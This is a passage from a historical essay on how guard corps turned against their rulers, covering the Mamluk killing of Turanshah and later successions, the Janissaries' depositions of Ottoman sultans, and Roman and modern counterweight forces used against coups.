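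Turanshah took refuge in a wooden tower, which his attackers set on fire. He ran for the Nile with a spear in his side, offered to give up the throne, and died in the water on 2 May 1250. Most accounts name Baybars, a young officer of the Bahriyya and a future sultan, as the killer, and some name Aqtay.

Joinville saw part of this from his galley but cannot have heard the emirs' meeting, and he finished his memoir more than fifty years later. He calls the killers men of the *halqa*, a word for elite regiments close to the sultan. El-Merheb thinks Joinville sometimes confused the *halqa* with the Bahriyya, and argues that the *halqa* regiments Husam al-Din had commanded did not include the Bahriyya. Still, Joinville and the Arabic historians agree about the motive. Turanshah had given the officers' posts to his own followers, and the officers expected worse after the war.

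### Whether the victory released the regiment

The crusade may have kept the Bahriyya loyal to a sultan they disliked, and its defeat would then have removed their reason to put up with him. McMahon and Slantchev's model would predict this, and the timing fits, since the mamluks killed Turanshah 26 days after they captured Louis. It happened again ten years later. In September 1260 the Egyptian army defeated the Mongols at Ayn Jalut in Palestine, and within two months Baybars and other officers had murdered the sultan Qutuz on the road back to Cairo.

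This is an interpretation of the officers' behaviour, and Joinville does not say they thought this way. His old emir fears what Turanshah will do once the sultan no longer needs his officers. He does not argue that Egypt could do without a sultan now that the crusaders were beaten. The war had protected both sides by giving each a reason to keep the other. As it ended, each side had to guess how soon the other would act. The emirs in Joinville's account wanted to strike before Damietta surrendered, while Turanshah still had business to finish.

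Egypt also had enemies besides the crusaders. El-Merheb writes that Husam al-Din had favoured a treaty with Louis before the invasion, partly because he feared the sultan of Aleppo and other Ayyubid princes in Syria. Killing Turanshah gave those princes a grievance and an excuse to attack. Within months the sultan of Aleppo had taken Damascus, and he soon tried to invade Egypt. If the officers had been weighing outside threats carefully, the threat from Syria should have made them hesitate.

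El-Merheb stresses Louis's captivity more than his defeat. He argues that the captivity gave the mamluks the right circumstances for the murder, and that Louis's stalling over terms afterwards let them pose as the protectors of Egypt. Posing as protectors could have helped them even if the threat had played no part in their decision.

Qutuz may also have been murdered because he had reportedly refused to make Baybars governor of Aleppo. In Samarra, the Turks killed al-Mutawakkil without any great victory beforehand. The end of the war probably determined when Turanshah died, but his treatment of his father's officers better explains why they wanted him dead.

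### A widow, a husband and a child

The officers met in the sultan's tent and chose Shajar al-Durr as ruler. Al-Salih had bought her as a slave and married her after she bore him a son, Khalil, who had died young. She signed decrees as "mother of Khalil", which tied her to the dynasty. Aybak, one of al-Salih's older mamluks, became commander of the army. Within a week, her government released Louis for a ransom and recovered Damietta.

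The Ayyubid emirs of Syria refused to recognise her. So did the caliph, who offered to send Egypt a man if it had none of its own. After about three months she gave up the throne and married Aybak, who became sultan in her place. Five days later the Bahriyya and other regiments forced him to accept a co-sultan, al-Ashraf Musa, an Ayyubid boy of about six. Aybak also announced that he was only the caliph's representative.

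The Praetorians had needed a candidate whom the senate and the provinces would accept, and the officers in Cairo similarly needed a ruler whom Syria and Baghdad would accept. Aybak, Aqtay and Baybars had also all been slaves of the same master, and none of them had an obvious right to command the others. An Ayyubid child on the throne kept Aybak from ruling over officers who were his equals.

Aybak became master of the Bahriyya by building a following they did not control. He shut their headquarters on Roda, bought and promoted mamluks of his own, and in 1254 had them murder the Bahriyya's leader, Aqtay, in the citadel. He then ruled without the child sultan. Many of the Bahriyya, including Baybars and the future sultan Qalawun, fled to Syria and hired themselves out to Ayyubid princes. They had known nobody outside the barracks as new recruits, but they could now find other employers because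 they were known as the soldiers who had beaten Louis IX.

In 1257 Aybak arranged to marry a daughter of the ruler of Mosul, and Shajar al-Durr had servants kill him in his bath. His mamluks wanted to execute her, and the surviving Salihiyya protected her for a time, but slave women of Aybak's household beat her to death. *The Dynastic Impulse* argues that the first mamluk rulers and their rivals kept trying to marry into established dynasties or to found families of their own. Even men whom al-Salih had recruited because they had no family wanted one once they had a throne to protect.

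### The guard recruits itself

Baybars became sultan in 1260. The guard now ruled the state and chose its own next generation. Baybars and his successors kept running the system that had produced them: they sent merchants to buy boys, trained and freed them, and gave the best of them commands. Baybars bought about 4,000 mamluks and Qalawun between 6,000 and 7,000, while their commanders bought others for their own households.

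This solved one problem that had destroyed the Ayyubids, since no family stood above the regiments for them to overthrow. But each sultan's recruits were tied to him personally, so the difficulty returned at every succession. A new sultan found his predecessor's men in the citadel, in the governorships and on the best iqtas. They could overthrow him if he left them there, but removing them gave them the same grievance that had motivated the officers of 1250.

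Qalawun's mamluks put his son al-Nasir Muhammad on the throne as a child, then dethroned him, and in 1309 they pushed him out a second time. He came back in 1310 with support from Syria and immediately gave commands to more than thirty of his own mamluks. He imprisoned, exiled or killed the officers who had opposed him, and in 1311 and 1316 he turned on most of his father's other men. The sultanate had about 10,000 mamluks when his brother Khalil died in 1293 and about 2,000 by 1316. Al-Nasir Muhammad then ruled until his death in 1341.

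Turanshah started replacing his father's officers within weeks of arriving, while they controlled the camp and he had only a small retinue. Al-Nasir Muhammad purged officers in stages, when he had men ready to take their posts. But the purges left him with far fewer trained soldiers.

Buying his own mamluks did not always protect a master either. They could still kill the man who had bought, raised and freed them if he threatened their position or treated them harshly enough. Sultan Hasan began to promote the freeborn sons of mamluks, and in 1361 his own mamluk Yalbugha killed him. Yalbugha tried to bring back the strict training of earlier reigns, and in 1366 his own mamluks killed him for it.

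### The sons who became sultan

Nearly every Mamluk sultan tried to leave the throne to a son, and many succeeded for a while, even though a mamluk's son was not supposed to inherit his father's position. The table lists some of these sons alongside the heirs of al-Mutasim and al-Salih.

| Father | Heir | What the heir did | What his father's men did |
|---|---|---|---|
| al-Mutasim | al-Mutawakkil, after his brother | Killed one commander and began to seize another's estates | Killed him in 861 |
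| al-Salih Ayyub | Turanshah | Gave the chief offices to his own followers | Killed him in 1250 |
| Baybars | Baraka | Favoured a circle of young mamluks over his father's officers | Forced him to abdicate in 1279 |
| Qalawun | al-Nasir Muhammad | Reigned as a boy, then came back and purged them | Removed him twice, then lost to him |
| Barsbay | Yusuf | Had almost no time to do anything | A senior commander, Jaqmaq, deposed him in 1438 |

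Qalawun's descendants were often only figureheads. *The Politics of the Mamluk Sultanate* (Humphreys 2005) describes the four decades after al-Nasir Muhammad's death as a puppet sultanate. Only two of the family's later sultans lasted for any length of time, and neither gained control of the political system. The emirs enthroned one sultan, Kujuk, as an infant. He had no trained men to promote, so whoever acted for him could keep the offices for their own faction.

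In the fifteenth century, the succession of a sultan's son became close to a formality. A dying sultan named his son as heir, the officers swore to obey the son, and then the strongest officer took the throne from him. Jaqmaq deposed Barsbay's son, Inal deposed Jaqmaq's son in 1453, and Khushqadam deposed Inal's son in 1461. Barsbay, Jaqmaq and Inal had all once belonged to Barquq, and the loyalty they could expect from one another as comrades did not extend to their sons.

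Yosef (2012), in *Ethnic Groups, Social Relationships and Dynasty in the Mamluk Sultanate (1250-1517)*, denies that any principle ever excluded mamluks' sons from their fathers' privileges. He argues that by custom a mamluk's son had a claim to his father's allowance, iqta, rank and office, in that order of strength, as well as to his personal property. Sons of sultans had first claim on the throne if they were fit for it, which mainly meant being adults. After 1382 sultans rarely had adult sons, because the Circassian mamluks who now dominated the sultanate had children late and repeated outbreaks of plague killed many of those children. With no grown sons to receive their privileges, sultans and emirs passed them to their mamluks instead.

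The heirs' youth is a good explanation of why so few could defend themselves, but it doesn't fit every case. Inal's son Ahmad was about thirty when he succeeded his father and had held high command, yet Khushqadam removed him within months. Ahmad had no regiment of his own, and the men he needed had belonged to his father or an earlier sultan. Yosef's claim that sultans' sons were usually adults before 1382 is also less convincing, since al-Nasir Muhammad was a child at his first accession, as were several of his descendants.

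The dispute affects how much of the trouble to blame on designing guards to depend on their masters. If the officers excluded sons on principle, the system itself caused the fight at every succession. If sons lost because they were children, plague and late marriage contributed, and hereditary kingdoms elsewhere had the same difficulty with child kings.

### Ibn Khaldun on kinsmen and clients

Ibn Khaldun drafted the *Muqaddimah*, the introduction to his history of the world, in 1377 in what is now Algeria, five years before he moved to Egypt. In it he explained how rulers fall under the control of their own servants. A dynasty, he argued, wins power through *asabiyya*, the group feeling that makes people fight for one another, which is strongest among kin. But the relatives who helped the ruler win the throne regard themselves as his partners. He wants the glory and the revenue for himself,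 so he humbles them, and he needs outsiders to help him do it.

Ibn Khaldun wrote that the ruler gives money and high office to clients and freed slaves, who have no claim to share his throne, and that they become closer to him than his family. Ibn Khaldun saw this as a symptom of a fatal disease in the dynasty, because the people who would have fought for it as their own are now its enemies, and the newcomers fight for pay. His main example was the Abbasids. By the reigns of al-Mutasim and al-Wathiq, he wrote, the Arabs had lost their group feeling, and the caliphs kept power with the help of Persians, Turks and other clients who later took control.

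He also described how a minister or courtier comes to control a ruler, usually one who inherited as a child. The minister keeps the ruler in the palace with his pleasures and teaches him that a king's work is to sit on the throne and receive greetings, while the minister runs the army and the treasury. The minister rarely takes the royal title, because the people and the army still respect the dynasty and would turn on him. This is a fair description of Samarra in the 860s and of Cairo under the later descendants of Qalawun. It explains why Aybak wanted an Ayyubid boy beside him, but not why he could do without the boy four years later.

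Despite this theory, Ibn Khaldun approved of a state run entirely by freed slaves. He thought God had sent the Mamluks to rescue Islam after the Abbasids had sunk into luxury and the Mongols had taken Baghdad. In a later part of the history he called their slavery a hidden blessing. The recruits came from the steppe with the toughness of nomads, became sincere Muslims, and had not grown up among the comforts of a city. Merchants kept bringing new recruits, so each intake could replace the last.

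Ibn Khaldun's theory of dynastic decay is compatible with his praise of the Mamluks. In his theory, a dynasty decays because its sons and grandsons grow up in comfort and lose the qualities that won the throne. The Mamluks did not depend on their grandsons, because they kept buying new soldiers who had grown up in hardship, as the first Mamluks had. He also had practical reasons to praise them, since Barquq gave him teaching posts and made him a chief judge. Even if he was right about the soldiers' quality, fresh recruits did not solve the problem of succession, because each new intake belonged to a new master who would also die and leave an heir.

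### How strong was khushdashiyya?

Most historians follow Ayalon in treating the master and khushdashiyya as central to Mamluk politics. Yosef tested this by searching biographical dictionaries and chronicles for the origins, marriages, relatives and alliances of sultans and emirs across the whole period. He concludes that family, marriage and ethnic origin mattered more than most historians have believed, and that ties between mamluks became central only after 1382.

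For the period before that, he finds that writers clearly distinguished a man's brothers by birth from his comrades, and that ties of blood and marriage came first. Mamluks had a special place in their master's household only if he had no sons. Most of the emirs who became sultan were related to earlier sultans by blood or marriage. Contemporaries called the regime the state of the Turks, and later of the Circassians, but very rarely a state of mamluks.

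Ethnic loyalty could compete with loyalty to a master. Yosef cites several cases in which Mongols in Egypt acted together politically, although some had come as prisoners of war and others as free refugees. Kitbugha, a Mongol whom Qalawun had owned, became sultan in 1294, and his critics accused him of favouring Mongol immigrants over everyone else. If khushdashiyya, the bond among freedmen of the same master, had been the strongest tie, we would expect him to have favoured Qalawun's other freedmen.

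Yosef attributes the change after 1382 to the kind of men who now reached the top. Circassians and other non-Turks had usually been Christians and, until then, mostly prisoners of war. Masters seem to have freed them later than Turks, so they married later, and few could bring their relatives to Egypt. Men without families put more weight on their comrades, and writers began to use ordinary family words for mamluks only in this period. On this view, khushdashiyya, the bond between comrades, grew strongest where masters had cut men off most completely from their kin. That supports the idea that isolation binds soldiers to each other, even though Yosef is arguing against Ayalon.

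He also disputes the belief that masters freed their mamluks automatically at the end of training. Until about 1310, he finds, many mamluks remained slaves until their master died, and freeing them on schedule became the norm only under Barquq. These men had spent their whole adult lives in one household, then lost their owner and gained their freedom at the same time. They might have felt closer to their comrades as a result, or simply glad to be free of them all, but the chronicles seldom record which.

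The events of the 1250s give some support to both sides. Al-Salih's freedmen acted together to kill Turanshah, chose their master's widow to rule, and later tried to protect her. But Aybak had Aqtay murdered and drove the Bahriyya out of Egypt, though all of them had served al-Salih. Khushdashiyya helped men plan a coup because they knew whom to approach, but it did much less to keep the peace among them once they held power.

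Turanshah had threatened the posts of many officers at once, and these officers lived in the same camp and commanded the same troops. Those shared circumstances might have been enough to cause the coup of 1250 without khushdashiyya, the officers' brotherly feeling. The Praetorians killed Pertinax without such a bond. Khushdashiyya probably made the Bahriyya quicker and more confident, but nobody can now separate its effect from that of their common interest.

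Broadbridge complains that scholars have long treated mamluks' birth families as irrelevant because the system was supposed to replace them. Scholars could also overstate the importance of family, since Yosef's evidence comes from men important enough for chroniclers to record their marriages, and marriage mattered most to men like a sultan's son-in-law. The ordinary soldiers in the barracks had no such connections, and they made up most of the force that any plotter needed. Humphreys noted in 2005 that everyone wrote about the importance of the Mamluk household, yet nobody had reconstructed one for the years before 1517. He thought the biographical dictionaries held enough material to do it for at least a few emirs.

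## How the Janissaries acquired families, trades and allies

From the late sixteenth century the Janissaries increasingly married, traded and found allies among the people of Istanbul, which made them harder to command. The Bahriyya, by contrast, were still largely cut off from Egyptian society when they killed Turanshah.

After Mehmed II conquered Constantinople in 1453, he sent most of his army away and kept 1,500 Janissaries to protect the city. According to İstanbul Tarihi's *A Chronology of Political Events (1453-1826)*, they could not carry weapons in the streets. Yılmaz (2011), in *The Economic and Social Roles of Janissaries*, used the estate records of 173 Janissaries who lived in Istanbul in the seventeenth century. Of the 115 whose residence she could identify, only fifteen had lived in the barracks.

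### Wives and sons

The marriage ban weakened during the sixteenth century. Sultans first let older men marry, then the exception spread. Of the 173 men in the estate records, 85 were married. Yılmaz infers that the city had about 18,000 Janissary households, but admits this is a guess. The true number was probably lower, because men who died leaving property were likely to be older and more settled than other Janissaries. In 1631 the reformer Aziz Efendi urged the sultan to move the men back into barracks and forbid them to marry, as the old law required. Yılmaz found decrees against Janissaries who traded or abused civilians, but none that forbade them to live in the city.

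Janissary fathers wanted places in the corps for their sons. At first the sons joined the novices and worked for years alongside boys from the levy. Gül (2025), in *Yeniçeri Maaş Belge ve Defterlerinin Usul ve Muhteva Bakımından Tetkiki*, a study of the corps' pay records, found that in the early 1600s officers began to enrol sons directly in their fathers' companies by recording them as orphans. The would-be reformer who finished the corps' most complete rulebook in 1610–11 called himself a Janissary by descent from his father and grandfather.

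Outsiders also joined the corps. Commanders enrolled their personal servants, and senior cavalrymen enrolled their sons. Officers took bribes to give dead men's places to shepherds, peasants and criminals, and in 1623 the finance minister, Mustafa Pasha, openly allowed outsiders to take these places. Janissaries pressed the government to favor their sons and grandsons over Christian boys, and the levy of Christian boys died out in the first half of the eighteenth century.

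The government also had a military reason to relax the rules. Yılmaz explains that handguns let the army train useful infantrymen quickly, and that long wars against Iran and the Habsburgs required many more of them. The levy was too slow to supply these men.

### How many of them were soldiers?

Gül puts the corps at between 7,000 and 12,000 men from the reign of Mehmed II to that of Süleyman I (1520–1566). It grew to about 40,000 by the start of the seventeenth century and about 70,000 by its end. Later, more than 100,000 men drew its pay even in peacetime. The oldest complete payroll, from 1526, fills 79 pages, while the last surviving one, from 1778–79, fills 1,516.

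The figures below for the years up to 1664 come from Yılmaz, who took them from budgets, pay registers and earlier archival studies. The later figures come from Historia Scripta's *A Glimpse into the Past*, a popular account, and are less reliable.

| Date | Men on the roll |
|---|---|
| 1567–68 | 12,798 |
| 1623 | 35,925 |
| 1654 | about 42,100 |
| 1663–64 | 39,571 |
| 1680 | 54,222 |
| 1694–95 | 78,798 |
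| 1724–29 | 24,000 |
| 1730 | 98,726 |

The corps is very unlikely to have recruited 75,000 men around 1730, so the last jump probably came from changes in whom the clerks counted as well as from new recruits.

Many of the men on the roll did not fight. The corps had once removed soldiers who were too old or badly injured and found them a living elsewhere. Under Selim II (1566–1574) it began to keep them on the roll as pensioners. It also had "guards", older men who stayed behind to watch the barracks when the others went to war. Around 1620 the author of an advice book, the *Kitab-ı Müstetab*, complained that there were more than 7,000 pensioners and guards, although barely 1,000 men were really unfit, and that healthy soldiers bought these posts to stay in Istanbul. He was arguing for reform and may have exaggerated, but the register of 1663–64 lists 8,889 pensioners and 1,380 guards.

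That register lists 39,571 men in the regiments. Of these, 19,460 were serving outside Istanbul, mostly in Crete and on the Iranian frontier, 17,568 were in the capital, and 2,543 had failed to report for duty. The corps was also paying the pensioners and 3,531 orphans, which brings the total to about 52,000 people. A little over a third of them were on campaign or in a fortress. Yılmaz warns that the register may show the corps in unusually good order, because the Köprülüs, a strong family of grand viziers, had recently restored discipline.

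According to Gül's figures, only 8,966 of the 30,588 men who drew Janissary pay in Istanbul in 1764 had to go on campaign. In the fortresses, 17,837 of the 50,260 men paid in 1757–58 were pensioners.

To fight a war, the government therefore had to enrol temporary Janissaries. In 1737, only 6,141 men joined the grand vizier's army with their old companies. Officers had enrolled 10,484 new men in Istanbul, and clerks at the front signed up 62,611 more. By the time wages were due, 52,187 had gone home and others had moved to fortresses, so the treasury paid only 22,000 men. Gül thinks this suited the government, which wanted a large army in summer and a small wage bill afterwards.

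### Bad coin and second jobs

Janissaries were paid in a small silver coin called the akçe. In 1585–86 the government cut its silver content by almost half, and the coin remained unstable until the 1640s. In 1589 the Janissaries stormed the palace over their pay. EBSCO's *Second Janissary Revolt in Constantinople* attributes the revolt partly to inflation. Sultan Murad III gave them the heads of the officials they blamed.

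Wages also came late. In the eighteenth century the treasury often merged two of the four yearly payments, and it paid most fortress garrisons once a year. The 99 men at Bağdadcık, a fort on the Georgian frontier, at one point received several years' pay at once. Men who could not live on the wages the sultan paid had to earn money in other ways.

Some Janissaries sold goods in the street, while others became merchants, wholesalers or moneylenders. The historian Cemal Kafadar at first thought Janissaries stayed in petty trade, outside the guilds that organised Istanbul's crafts. He later concluded that higher-ranking men had also joined the guilds. Craftsmen also joined the Janissaries, because Janissaries paid no taxes and answered to their own officers when they broke the law. From the 1660s, court clerks often gave a man the Janissary title *beşe* without calling him an infantryman. Yılmaz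 found this most often among men who belonged to a guild or practised a trade, and she suspects the clerks were unsure what to call them.

The companies also held common funds as charitable endowments, which lent money at interest. *Halcyon Days XII* (2025) traces the endowments' involvement in the coffee and slave trades. A Janissary could borrow from his company and sell through its contacts, so the corps helped its men earn a living without the sultan, even though he had built it to make them depend on him.

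Trade did not always make men avoid war. In 1663–64 the 10th company sent 180 of its 215 men on campaign, although its commander worked closely with the candle-makers' guild, whose members collected loans and taxes for him. The 56th company, which supervised food shipments into Istanbul, sent only 88 of its 544 men.

Janissaries with homes had ordinary household worries. In 1613 a Janissary named Arslan Beşe complained to the court that fishermen drinking at the tavern next door were looking at his family through the fence, and the court agreed that the tavern should close. A year earlier, Cemile, the wife of another Janissary, ran away with some of his belongings. She told the judge that he had been on three campaigns during their marriage and she could not stand it any more.

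### Wages for sale

Each Janissary had a certificate, the *esame*, that recorded his name and daily wage. When he died, the wage was supposed to go back to the treasury, but the corps kept part of it to pay new entrants and promotions. That part was never enough, so a man who wanted to return to the roll had to find a vacant wage himself. People therefore paid for dead men's certificates. People also hid deaths to keep the wages, and the government rewarded informers with money or a raise.

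Gül reconstructs the case of a pensioner named Ali Mehmed, who gave his certificate to a barracks officer so the officer could collect his pay, then went home and fell ill. In 1715 the clerks recorded him as dead and gave his 12 akçes a day to someone else. When he asked for his place back, they answered that his company had only one Ali Mehmed, who was still on the roll. They eventually accepted that there had been two and reinstated him with wages taken from other vacancies.

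According to Historia Scripta, the government allowed the sale of Janissary pay certificates after the corps' success in the Peloponnese in 1715. Buyers could now own a claim on the sultan's treasury without serving him. The certificates were property that their owners would defend against the sultan. But they had value only while the treasury could pay, so their owners also had an interest in keeping the Ottoman state solvent.

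### Two depositions under the old rules

The Janissaries had already helped replace a sultan before they regained most of these ties. In 1444 Murad II handed his throne to his twelve-year-old son, Mehmed. Two years later the Janissaries rioted in Edirne, then the main Ottoman capital, after the government debased the coinage. They won a raise of half an akçe a day, and the grand vizier, Çandarlı Halil Pasha, who opposed the boy's advisers, brought Murad back.

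In 1511 the Janissaries rioted to keep Prince Ahmed, the favourite son of the ailing Bayezid II, out of Istanbul. They preferred his warlike brother Selim. In April 1512 they forced Bayezid to abdicate in Selim's favour. Bayezid died about a month later on his way into retirement.

At that time the corps had several thousand men, most of them unmarried and recruited through the levy. The old rules therefore did not prevent the Janissaries from overthrowing a sultan. Their allies in these two cases were a minister and a prince, who already had power at court. In the seventeenth century, much of the city could join a Janissary rebellion.

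### The killing of Osman II

Osman II became sultan in 1618 at thirteen. In 1621 he led a disappointing campaign against Poland and blamed the Janissaries for it. The next spring he announced a pilgrimage to Mecca, which no reigning Ottoman sultan had ever made, and people in Istanbul said he really meant to raise a new army in Anatolia and Syria to replace the Janissaries.

The historian Baki Tezcan, whose work Yılmaz uses, searched ambassadors' reports and provincial records and found no conclusive proof of the plan, although Osman does seem to have intended something of the kind. The chronicle of Tugi, a former Janissary, shows that the soldiers believed the plan was real. They had heard that a palace guard was already recruiting in Damascus and Aleppo while pretending to collect grain. Another story, which nobody has confirmed, was that Osman would take the treasury with him and burn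 the record office, which held the soldiers' only proof of what he owed them.

On 18 May 1622 Janissaries, household cavalry and civilians gathered at the Süleymaniye mosque and marched through the city. Some accounts say they had a ruling from Esad Efendi, the chief mufti and the empire's highest religious authority. They tried to reach the sultan through his tutor, who was not at home, and then went to the grand vizier's palace, where his men attacked them. According to the later historian Naima, the crowd was unarmed. They went to the cavalry bazaar to buy weapons, but the shopkeepers feared looting and tried to keep them out.

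The next day they demanded that Osman cancel the pilgrimage and execute several officials, including the treasurer, because he had paid them in debased coin. The deputy grand vizier, Ahmed Pasha, had underpaid the pensioners and guards and dismissed 2,000 of the guards, so the men with the least military work had some of the strongest grievances. When Osman did not satisfy the crowd, the soldiers broke into the inner palace, found his uncle Mustafa and made him sultan. They took Osman to the Yedikule fortress, where he was strangled on 20 May.

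Someone in the palace may have helped the soldiers. Osman had killed one of his brothers before the Polish war, and his stepmother Kösem had young sons to protect. In *the assasination of sultan osman* (2011), a critic of Tezcan points out that Tezcan himself had noticed Kösem's interest in keeping Mustafa alive and changing the rules of succession. Tezcan nevertheless concluded that supporters of "limited monarchy" had acted first against the sultan's "absolutists". The critic has a fair point, because Kösem could have acted to protect her sons without holding any theory of monarchy. But she could not have brought the crowds into the streets by herself, and the soldiers' list of victims mostly reflects their own quarrels over pay.

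### 1648, 1703 and 1730

In August 1648 Janissary officers and leading religious scholars agreed to remove Sultan Ibrahim, whose spending and erratic government had alienated both groups. The chief mufti ruled against him. Ibrahim's mother, Kösem, gave the rebels her six-year-old grandson Mehmed to put on the throne, and executioners strangled Ibrahim ten days later.

The rising of 1703 began with the armourers, another corps of the household troops, who wanted back pay. Janissaries, students of religious law and tradesmen joined them. Istanbul's tradesmen had lost the court's business because Mustafa II was living in Edirne. His chief mufti, Feyzullah Efendi, had angered other scholars by giving many of the best religious posts to his own family. When the rebels marched on Edirne, the sultan's troops joined them.

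Patrona Halil, who led the rising of 1730, dealt in second-hand clothes and had Janissary connections. People were angry about lost territory in Iran, new taxes and the luxury of the court. Halil and a few companions called on the shopkeepers of the great bazaar to close, and the Janissaries joined them. Scholars negotiated with the palace. Ahmed III had his grand vizier killed to satisfy the rebels, but still had to abdicate.

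| Year | Sultan removed | Successor | Allies of the Janissaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1446 | Mehmed II | His father, Murad II | The grand vizier |
| 1512 | Bayezid II | His son Selim I | Selim and his supporters |
| 1622 | Osman II | His uncle Mustafa I | Cavalry, scholars, townspeople and possibly Kösem |
| 1648 | Ibrahim | His son Mehmed IV | Scholars and Kösem |
| 1703 | Mustafa II | His brother Ahmed III | Armourers, scholars and tradesmen |
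| 1730 | Ahmed III | His nephew Mahmud I | Tradesmen and scholars |

A table in *Crisis and Rebellion in the Ottoman Empire* lists sixteen uprisings in Istanbul between 1622 and 1740, five of which deposed a sultan. One of the five was in 1687, when an army defeated in Hungary turned against Mehmed IV. The other eleven uprisings left the sultan in place, and rebels often demanded a minister's execution or their pay. The troops did not always act together. In 1632 the Janissaries sided with Murad IV and abandoned the cavalry they had rebelled with.

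### Why they kept the dynasty

Every sultan in the table was succeeded by a close relative. Unlike the Mamluks, the Janissaries never tried to put one of their own officers on the throne in Istanbul.

Kafadar's account of the corps offers one explanation of why rebels replaced sultans but kept the dynasty. As the sultan's servant, a Janissary received food and pay in return for allegiance, which he renewed each time a new sultan took the throne. Janissaries refused the sultan's soup and overturned their cauldrons to announce that he had broken his side of the bargain. On paydays the grand vizier and the Janissary commanders received a sweet called *akide*, whose name comes from a word for contract. On this view, rebels could end their agreement with one sultan and make another with his brother, but without the dynasty they would have had nobody to serve and no claim to pay or tax exemption.

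Changes in the succession made it easier for rebels to find a replacement for the sultan. New sultans had often killed their brothers, which left few adult princes to choose from. When Ahmed I died in 1617, the court passed over his sons and enthroned his brother Mustafa. Tezcan's *The Second Ottoman Empire* discusses Mustafa's survival and the new preference for the eldest male. From then on, the palace usually held a brother, uncle or nephew of the sultan whom rebels could put on the throne in his place.

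Their allies also had reasons to keep the dynasty. A mufti could rule that a sultan was unfit, but scholars owed their posts to the dynasty. Other troops were unlikely to accept a Janissary as sultan. Even the killing of Osman provoked a long revolt in eastern Anatolia under Abaza Mehmed Pasha, the governor of Erzurum, who took revenge on any Janissaries he caught. In distant Algiers, where such rivals were weaker, Janissary officers took over the government in 1659, although they still recognised the sultan.

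### Corruption or representation?

Seventeenth-century Ottoman reformers thought the Janissary corps had once been sound but had decayed. They complained that outsiders had bought their way in and that soldiers had become shopkeepers who deposed sultans to protect their privileges. Many later historians accepted this account. Yılmaz distrusts these complaints because the Ottoman elite who had risen through the levy had reason to blame newcomers, and she found that high-ranking officers were also in business.

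Tezcan rejects the word "decline" for the period as a whole. According to the review *A Second Ottoman Empire*, he describes a new kind of empire that emerged from the late sixteenth century, with a more open ruling class, a more market-based economy and a monarchy more restrained by law. He starts from other scholars' comparison with England, where the monarchy became more limited under the Stuarts. Yılmaz compares the Janissary risings with European bread riots, in which crowds punished officials who failed to provide what people thought their rulers owed them.

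The corruption view explains the payrolls well but the revolts less well. The state paid more than 30,000 Janissaries in its capital and could send fewer than 9,000 to war, which was poor value whatever the rest did for the city. But the corps had already overthrown two sultans while the old discipline held, and the sultans' debased coin helped push soldiers into trade. The reformers also made absenteeism sound worse than it was in 1663–64, when about 6 per cent of the men in the regiments failed to report.

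Tezcan's view explains why scholars and tradesmen joined the later revolts, and why a sultan who threatened the Janissaries could find much of Istanbul against him. But the rebels of 1622 wanted proper coin, the pilgrimage cancelled and certain men dead. They did not ask for a council or a law to bind the next sultan, so the only limit they put on later sultans was the fear of another riot.

The Janissaries were also unreliable representatives of the townspeople. Residents of Galata, across the harbour, complained in 1604 that Janissaries were assaulting them and kidnapping merchants, and in one historian's sample of Istanbul court cases soldiers accounted for 24 of 70 violent crimes. In 1651, when Janissary commanders had great influence in the government, it forced bad coin on the guilds, which closed their shops and marched on the palace. The corps defended townsmen when their interests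 matched its own, which happened more often once many Janissaries were townsmen themselves. It limited the sultan's power mostly as a side effect of protecting its pay.

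## What rulers did to keep or break their guards

A ruler who feared his guard could assign other soldiers to watch it, dismiss its men and hire new ones, or destroy it. Emperors and sultans tried all three, sometimes more than one at once.

### Setting other soldiers against the guard

Augustus kept a small private bodyguard of Germans, most of them horsemen from the lower Rhine with no part in Roman politics. They were loyal, but too few to control the Praetorians. When Chaerea and his fellow plotters killed Caligula in 41, the Germans arrived too late to save him, but they killed several of the assassins and some uninvolved senators. In 68 Galba suspected the Germans of favouring a rival and, according to Suetonius, sent them home without a reward. When the Praetorians turned on him a few months later, he had no bodyguard of his own.

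The city cohorts were a weak check on the Praetorians. They took orders from the city prefect, a senator, and not from the praetorian prefects. But Rome had only three of them to nine praetorian cohorts, and the city cohorts lived in the Praetorians' camp. In 41 they backed the senate for a day and then went over to Claudius.

Tiberius had more success with the night watch, Rome's firemen and police. When he had Sejanus arrested in 31, his agent promised the Praetorians on duty a reward, sent them back to camp and posted the night watch around the senate in their place. Sejanus was overthrown without a fight, but the guardsmen resented the emperor's greater trust in the night watch and burned and looted parts of the city.

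Emperors could also divide the command, though Sejanus held it alone. Dio has an adviser tell Augustus to appoint two praetorian prefects, since relying on one man is dangerous and relying on more than two causes confusion.

The Ottoman sultans' household cavalry, which was recruited largely from the palace schools and had its own officers, was a rival to the Janissaries. Murad IV exploited the rivalry in 1632, but ten years earlier both corps had marched against Osman II because they resented being paid in debased coin.

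The Seljuk minister Nizam al-Mulk advised rulers in his *Book of Government* never to recruit an army from a single people, because such soldiers make trouble together and do not compete in battle. His model was Mahmud of Ghazna, an eleventh-century sultan whose army included Turks, Arabs, Indians and men from the mountains south of the Caspian. On campaign each people guarded its own part of the camp at night, and no group dared move for fear of the others.

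Regiments within a mixed army could also fight each other. In Cairo in the 1060s, Turkish and black African regiments of the Fatimid caliph went to war, and the victorious Turks plundered his treasury. He eventually called in Badr al-Jamali, a general in Syria, who arrived with his own troops, had the Turkish commanders murdered and then ran the state himself.

### What a second force does to a plot

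Modern political scientists have studied this method in more detail, mostly in countries where armies have often overthrown governments. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, examined Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, whose rulers all built a military force parallel to the regular army. He argues that such a force needs to be loyal, close to the capital and strong enough to fight any units that reach the palace, but does not have to be able to win a civil war. He adds that it should answer to the ruler through a separate chain of command.

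When a ruler has built parallel forces, an officer planning a coup has to bring in more units to be sure of winning. Each added unit means more people to approach and more messages, which makes it more likely that somebody will report the plot. Quinlivan thinks professional training makes officers more cautious, because they understand how much force a coup requires. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad, who took power in 1970 and built several parallel forces, was still president when Quinlivan wrote.

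One of these forces nearly turned on Asad. His brother Rifaat commanded the Defense Companies, the largest force in Damascus. After Asad fell ill in late 1983, he began to suspect that Rifaat wanted to succeed him, and he moved other elite units into the city. The two sides faced each other for weeks in early 1984 before Rifaat gave way. Asad survived because he had other units to set against his brother's. He later sent Rifaat abroad and shrank the Defense Companies.

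De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) tested counterweights with statistics on security forces in many countries and sixteen case studies. It found that counterweights make coup attempts less likely to succeed, mostly because they give some soldiers a reason to resist. Making it harder for plotters to coordinate, the mechanism Quinlivan stresses, mattered less. Counterweights were not associated with fewer attempts, and the odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force.

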